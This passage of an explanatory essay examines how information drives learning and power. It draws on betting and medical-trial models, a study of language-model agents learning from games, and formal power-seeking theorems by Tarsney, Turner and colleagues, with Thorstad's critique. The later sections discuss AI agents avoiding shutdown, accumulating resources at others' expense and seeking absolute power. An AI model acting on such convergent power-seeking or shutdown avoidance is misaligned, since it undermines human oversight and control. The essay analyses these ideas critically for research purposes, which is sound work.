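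The agent also needs informative signals that use few of its resources. Suppose the better-informed bettor has to pay for information about the coin. A fee of 1% of their wealth per round halves their net advantage, so they take about 456 rounds instead of 228 to reach half of the wealth. A 2% fee slightly exceeds the advantage, so their share declines.

An agent's rewards or resources level off only if there is a limit on what it can win. The doctor's limit is the success rate of the better treatment, and the bettor's is the total wealth in the pool. Kelly's gambler has no such limit as long as the bookmaker offers the same odds and can afford to pay. But his wealth can grow only so fast, because no betting rule can raise its growth rate above the rate at which the wire supplies information.

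#### When the environment shifts

Suppose the better-informed bettor holds 99% of the wealth when somebody replaces the coin with a fair one. If the bettor still believes in the old 60% probability, the rival is now better informed. The bettor's share typically falls to 50% after 225 rounds and to 1% after 450, so a bettor keeps nearly all the wealth only while their beliefs remain accurate.

Repeated changes can also keep an agent's average reward permanently below the ceiling. If B's success rate were redrawn every 100 patients, a doctor who restarted the earlier simple plan each time would average 0.655. If it were redrawn every ten patients, she would average only 0.620. Her regret would then grow in proportion to the number of patients and never level off. Similarly, in one of Qian's simulations, the loss from the agent's errors never falls to zero when the simulated world drifts. Qian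 acknowledges that the simulated worlds follow the theory's own assumptions, so the simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't test whether the theory fits the real world.

An agent that gives old results less weight adapts faster when its environment changes, but its beliefs never settle completely. In another simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors each staked a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends. The market price behaved as if each result lost 4% of its weight per round, so it mostly reflected the last 25 or so tosses. Because the coin never changed, the price's continued movement up and down was only noise.

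#### When rivals learn too

The rival in the example never changed their mind. Suppose that they instead start with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and update it by Bayes' rule after every toss. They then make smaller and smaller mistakes, and after n rounds the better-informed bettor's total advantage is only about

½ · ln(n / 4.1)

where the 4.1 is specific to a 60% coin. This grows very slowly. The better-informed bettor now has 7% of the wealth after 228 rounds and needs about 40,000 rounds to reach half. Getting to 99% takes nearly 400 million. For roughly the first seventy rounds the rival loses more by learning than they would have lost by insisting on 50%, because they read too much into the early tosses. After that, learning protects most of their wealth for a very long time.

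If both bettors are learning, the one with less to learn has the advantage. Blume and Easley prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, other things being equal, the market favours Bayesian traders whose priors include the truth and, among these, those who consider a smaller set of possibilities. In standard models, each additional unknown quantity adds about ½ · ln n to a learner's total loss. A bettor with one extra quantity to estimate therefore falls behind by a factor proportional to √n, which is far slower than the rate for a bettor who never learns. But if the simpler model leaves out the truth, its errors never go away, and the more flexible learner eventually overtakes it.

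*The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) applies the same mechanism to a population that learns about a shared environment. It traces differences in wealth partly to differences in what people know, and discusses whether general education could reverse long-term inequality. The two-bettor example suggests a limit on what education alone could achieve. A rival who learns from the start keeps most of their money, but one who starts after losing 99% of it keeps only the remaining 1%. They don't win the rest back, because learning gives them no advantage over the bettor who already knows the coin.

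### Language-model agents that learn from games

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI agents improve with experience. The agents were language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whose weights stayed fixed. After each batch of games, a model studied the records and revised the notes and programs it could use in later games. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a chess engine and then changed it after particular mistakes, such as throwing away winning positions by repeating moves.

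The games were chess, Go on a 5 × 5 board, Hex on a 6 × 6 board, and NetHack, a long adventure game in which the player sees only part of the map. The agents had twenty rounds of revision in the board games and forty in NetHack. In the harder version of chess, each round included 16 games for the agent to learn from, 12 test games against opponents in the same range of strength, and 12 test games against a stronger opponent. The agents never saw the records of the test games.

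To measure how quickly an agent learned, Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to its test scores:

score(C) = S₀ + A · Cʰ / (Cʰ + C₅₀ʰ)

C is the money spent so far on playing the training games and revising the notes. S₀ is the initial score, A is the total rise in score, C₅₀ is what it costs to reach half of that rise, and h sets the shape of the curve. *Plasticity* is the gain up to the first round at which the fitted curve reaches 90% of its rise, divided by what the agent had spent by then. An agent whose gain was under 10 points got a plasticity of zero.

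On this curve, reaching 90% of the rise takes nine times the resources needed to reach half of it if h is 1, and three times if h is 2. The formula makes the curve level off whatever the agent does, so the fit can show where an agent's scores flattened but can't be evidence that learning must level off. GPT-5.5 was still improving slowly at the end of its board games, so the fit couldn't locate its plateau.

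Some agents improved a great deal. In the harder chess games, Claude Fable 5's test score rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five rounds, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 25% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Averaged over the three board games, the fitted results were:

| Agent | Points gained per $1,000 |
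|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 |

Fable reached the highest final level, although Sol gained about five times as much per dollar. Learning speed and final level are therefore separate properties. Similarly, the doctor's final level depends on the treatments, while her speed depends on how she tests them.

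The board-game ranking didn't carry over to NetHack, where only Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't play the board games, improved reliably. Its average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, and the fitted curve reached 90% of its rise after eleven rounds and $1,073 of spending. Even after that, its average for a single round varied between 3,518 and 16,689. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the fastest learner on the board games, fell from about 570 to 420.

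Several agents levelled off or got worse for reasons mostly unrelated to running out of useful information. In the harder chess games, GPT-5.5 used its notes and programs for almost every move where they were relevant until the ninth round, and for at most half of those moves from then on, although the notes and programs hadn't changed. GPT-5.6 Luna had been losing games by exceeding its limit on model calls, so it wrote a rule to play the first legal move on the list. In one game, following this rule lost a knight and then allowed checkmate. An ideal Bayesian agent can't expect to do worse because of free evidence, but these agents could learn the wrong lesson from evidence or stop using what they had learned.

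The measurements are also noisy. With only 12 test games, the score of a player who wins half the time has a standard deviation of about 14 points. In NetHack, Singh and colleagues ran each model only once. Plasticity depends on what companies charge, so halving a model's price would double its measured plasticity without changing how it learns. The experiment had no control in which a model spent the same amount improving its programs without seeing results, so some of the gains may come from extra computation rather than experience.

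The conditions of the board games made a plateau unusually likely. The rules stayed the same, the opponents stayed within a fixed range of strength and didn't learn, and no score could exceed 100%. Winning also didn't give the agent more money, computing time or legal moves in the next game.

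## When information leads to more power

In the board games, winning gave an agent nothing extra to use in the next game. Elsewhere, learning can change what an agent is able to do. A doctor who finds a better treatment may attract more patients, and a firm that finds a cheaper process can afford another factory. *Power* here means the ability to achieve many different goals. Learning increases power under several formal definitions. Whether the extra power then leads to more learning, and so on without levelling off, is much less certain.

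### Why almost any goal makes information useful

Something is a *convergent instrumental goal* if it would help an agent achieve most of the other goals it might have. The usual examples are survival, money and information. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by comparing the *lotteries* an agent can choose from in different positions. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a position offers a lottery if some plan the agent could follow from there leads to it. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers.

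By this definition, free information never reduces an agent's power. Any lottery the agent could have had without the information is still available, because the agent can follow the same plan whatever it learns. The argument is close to Good's proof, but it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

In the treatment example, a lottery is a probability that the treatment works. Without a trial, the doctor can give A, give B or choose between them at random, so she can get any probability from 0.5 to 0.6. After a free trial of B, she can get 0.633 by giving B only if the trial succeeded, or 0.467 by giving B only if it failed. The range widens equally at both ends, so the trial would help a saboteur who wanted the treatment to fail as much as it helps the doctor. If A's rate were 0.7, the range would be 0.5 to 0.7 with or without the trial, and neither would gain anything.

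Tarsney then asks what an agent with unknown goals would do. He assigns its utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another, leaves every pattern of utilities possible, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose a position that offers a larger set of lotteries than one that offers only some of that set. If the extra lotteries extend the smaller set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

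These theorems are about agents that maximise expected utility, and they rarely apply exactly because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, running a month-long trial first rules out treating the patient today.

### Why options often have no ranking by power

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an unknown agent will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent with a *veto* can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent with a *boost* can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

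| What the agent wants | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| One particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the veto, while agents that are hard to please prefer the boost. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose. A measure of power must therefore either leave such pairs unranked or make predictions that fail for some agents. The same problem arises in ranking sources of information. Of the two medical tests that Blackwell's condition left unranked, one was useful only to the surgeon and the other only to the doctor with the cheap drug.

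An agent's choices are easier to predict if it has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so agents would want it whether they are easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still turn down such power if its other prospects were very good or if it had to give up a lot to get it.

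Whether any AI system will have such a chance is an empirical question. If future systems live among many other powerful agents, as people do now, seeking power will be risky and will close off other options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that we might then learn relatively little from his theorems about what those systems will do.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give each state a number instead:

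POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*(s, R) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function picked at random, V*(s, R) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can get from state s under R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per round. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over the goals it might have.

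Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move straight to any of k states and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1), which is the average value of the highest of k such rewards.

This definition assumes that the agent knows the best plan for every goal. As Turner and colleagues point out, a person could always pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. A second version of the definition therefore replaces the best plan with the one the agent would follow given what it knows.

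In one example, an agent makes two moves and ends up in one of five final states. Two of these states are very hard to find because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. At first the agent knows nothing and moves at random, so its POWER is 1/2. After some experimenting, it can reliably reach the other three states, and its POWER rises to 3/4. If it also discovers the two rare actions, its POWER rises to 5/6. The agent's starting state and available actions stay the same throughout, so its POWER rises only because it knows more about what the actions do.

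This example illustrates how learning can increase an agent's power, but no theorem guarantees that it always does. An agent that drew the wrong lesson from its experience, as GPT-5.6 Luna did at chess, could lose power under the same measure.

The gains in the example shrink from 0.25 to 0.083, and POWER can never exceed 1. But whether the gains shrink depends on which goals POWER is averaged over. Suppose that exactly one of the five final states has a reward of 1, with each state equally likely to be the rewarded one, and the others have no reward. The agent's POWER would then rise from 1/5 to 3/5 to 1, and each new state it learned to reach would add 1/5. If most goals are hard to satisfy, learning can keep adding to power at a steady rate until there are no more states to discover.

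More power by this measure isn't always worth having, even if gaining it takes no resources. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is the best move for two-thirds of reward functions. The agent can reach more final states from the more powerful position, but going there is a detour for most goals. An agent that already knows its goal may do better by giving up some options.

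#### Controlling an observation and learning from it

Empowerment, which the Crafter study measured in players, is a different formal measure. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what the agent will observe a set number of steps later. In a world without randomness, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about at that step. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of the number of steps is arbitrary, and that two positions can get the same score even though one allows more control over the whole path.

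An agent can't fully control an observation and also learn from it. Let A be the agent's action, S an unknown state and O the observation that follows. Write I for the information that one quantity gives about another, and H for entropy. Then:

I(A; O) + I(S; O | A) ≤ H(O)

The term I(A; O) measures how much the action determines the observation, and I(S; O | A) measures how much the agent learns about the state from the observation, given the action. A yes-or-no observation carries at most one bit, so if the action accounts for the whole bit, the agent learns nothing about the state from it. This is why the agent in the fire alarm story did worse when it controlled the smoke but could not see the fire.

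The limit applies to each observation separately. An agent can learn from some observations and use what it learns to control later ones, and richer sensors let it do more of both.

### What the theorems leave open

For their main results, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count how many ways of reassigning its rewards to different states make each action optimal. If one action leads to a copy of everything that another action leads to, and more, then under certain conditions it is optimal for at least as many reassignments as the other action. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reassignments, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources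 at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. An agent need not pursue everything that is useful for its goals, or be willing to pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

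He also objects that counting reassignments ignores the people who design the system. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value among these acts would rank another act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

In the most pointed objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can do nothing except count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there. Perhaps an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown and would avoid it. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails. But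 if the agent would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that advanced AI systems will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they say it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have goals like those of his random agents, but he points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but the theorems don't show that the chance is 50%.

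Dreamland doesn't weaken the narrower claim about information. Tarsney's argument that free information keeps every lottery available doesn't depend on the number of states, so splitting one state into thousands of copies makes no difference. It also holds for each utility function separately, including one that careful designers chose. But the claim covers only free information, and an agent that cares about privacy won't regard reading someone's letters as free. It may decide that the information isn't worth the intrusion.

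### Which new options make information more valuable

A more powerful agent has more options, but this doesn't always give it more reason to learn. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Making Information More Valuable*, works out when it does. Let V(b) be the most expected utility that an agent with beliefs b can get before its situation changes, and V̂(b) the most it can get afterwards. Every signal is worth at least as much as before, for every prior, exactly when the difference

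V̂(b) − V(b)

is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The change in a signal's value is the average of this difference over the posteriors minus the difference at the prior. As with the upward-bending graph behind Good's theorem, convexity means that the result can't be negative.

In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treats a hand that may have a sprain, a simple break or a break in which the bone has moved. At first she can do nothing or put on a cast. If surgery becomes available, she will use it only when she is confident that the bone has moved, and in those cases she would otherwise have used a cast. Because surgery replaces only one of her earlier choices, every signal is worth at least as much as before. Suppose instead that gentle exercises become available, which are a reasonable compromise when she is unsure whether the hand is broken. They replace doing nothing in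 some cases and the cast in others. Weak evidence that used to settle the choice between those two may now be worthless, because she will prescribe exercises either way.

The treatment example shows the same contrast. If the doctor gains a third treatment with a known success rate of 0.65, one trial of B is worth 0.008 instead of 0.033. Suppose instead that she gains the ability to give B to a second patient, at a cost equivalent to 0.7 successes. She would do this only if B's expected rate were above 0.7, in which case she would already be giving it to the first patient. Two trials of B are then worth 0.067 instead of 0.05.

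Removing options has a more predictable effect. Whitmeyer proves that if an agent loses some of the options it would have used in some circumstances, but keeps others, the loss can't make every signal more valuable.

Higher stakes make every signal more valuable, and so does repeating the same decision. One trial of B is worth 0.033 successes for a single later use, 3.3 for 100 uses and 333 for 10,000, if the same result applies to every use.

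Greater wealth alone doesn't necessarily make information more valuable. Whitmeyer considers people whose willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are. For them, more wealth lowers the value of information measured in utility. It also lowers the utility of an extra pound in the same proportion, so the price they would pay for the information stays the same. Extra resources give such a person more reason to learn only if those resources make larger or more frequent decisions possible.

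### When learning pays for more learning

Suppose each trial of B loses the equivalent of one success, however many patients will benefit. A doctor with ten later patients should not run even one trial, since it would gain only 0.33 of a success. With 100 later patients she should run two, and with 10,000 she should run about 32. If good results also attract patients, the larger clinic learns more, grows, and has even more reason to learn, while the small clinic never runs its first trial.

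This feedback could keep an agent's resources from levelling off, but not indefinitely if the agent investigates only one question. The doctor's expected net gain from the trials is 0.030 per patient with 100 patients and 0.073 with 10,000. With a million patients it would be about 0.079, just below the EVPI of 0.08. Her clinic might keep growing because she reinvests what she earns, but further trials of B would add almost nothing to its growth rate.

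An agent needs a supply of new questions for learning to keep accelerating its growth. Suppose that answering each one adds 8% to its resources. Ten answers would roughly double them, and thirty would multiply them by ten. If each answer instead added half as large a percentage as the one before, the agent's resources would never rise more than 17% above their starting level. If the second answer added half of 8%, the third a third of 8%, and so on, its resources would grow without limit, but after a million answers it would have only about three times what it started with.

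Whitmeyer's and Good's theorems concern only the value of information. They don't imply that an agent can turn what it learns into resources, or that it will keep finding questions as valuable to it as the last one. The claim that the whole cycle will continue in the real world is therefore a conjecture.

Thorstad examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that covers how an agent's resources grow but not how it learns. The agent divides its resources among regions of the universe, some of which give back more than it puts in. It will take resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them to do better elsewhere, and from a region it does care about when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, so they could give the region where people live a high enough weight that the agent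 would prefer to move resources into it. The model's theorem assumes that profitable opportunities exist, and doesn't predict how many an agent will find or when they will run out.

### What can stop the feedback

The larger clinic's advantage depends on the losses from a trial staying the same however many patients the clinic later treats. If a trial delayed treatment for every later patient, and each delay meant 0.04 fewer successes, the trial wouldn't be worth running at a clinic of any size, because each patient would lose more from the delay than they gained from the result. The small clinic may also be able to read the larger one's results without running a trial itself, and knowledge that is easy to copy doesn't give its discoverer a lasting lead.

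Other agents can also respond by taking options away. When the insurer in the earlier example learned that its customer knew whether a loss was coming, it withdrew the offer that guaranteed the customer £50. That lottery was no longer available, so the information reduced the customer's power by Tarsney's definition. His argument that information preserves every lottery assumes that nobody else reacts to it. Rivals can also limit growth by competing for a fixed total, which is why the better-informed bettor's share followed an S-shaped curve.

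Competition may be strongest among agents that plan far ahead. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for simulated agents moving around mazes. For a short-sighted agent, every junction gave about the same POWER. The further ahead the agents planned, the more POWER was concentrated in a few central squares from which they could get anywhere quickly. In later experiments with two agents, those with unrelated goals tended to compete for such positions. The mazes were tiny and the agents already knew the best plans, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that are still learning.

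When other people respond to someone's options, having more of them can be a disadvantage. A commenter on Harris's work gives the example of a buyer who publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000 for a used car. The seller would have liked up to $10,000 but will settle for $5,000, so the buyer gets a better deal by giving up the option of paying more. People also don't always have to compete for power. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so by his definition they all have absolute power over the pizza.

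An agent's goals can also limit how much it wants to learn. If an agent wants to cure a thousand patients and is already certain it can, nothing it could learn would improve the result. Similarly, an agent with absolute power that knows what it wants can already guarantee its favourite outcome, so the EVPI is zero. Information can therefore help an agent gain power, then stop being valuable once the agent can guarantee what it wants.

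Power itself may fall after that. Harris suggests that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would first accumulate power just as useful for making thumbtacks or pencils. It would then use up that power on paperclips, and each step would leave it less able to do anything else. Harris proposes testing this hypothesis by tracking an agent's POWER as it moves through a maze towards its goal.
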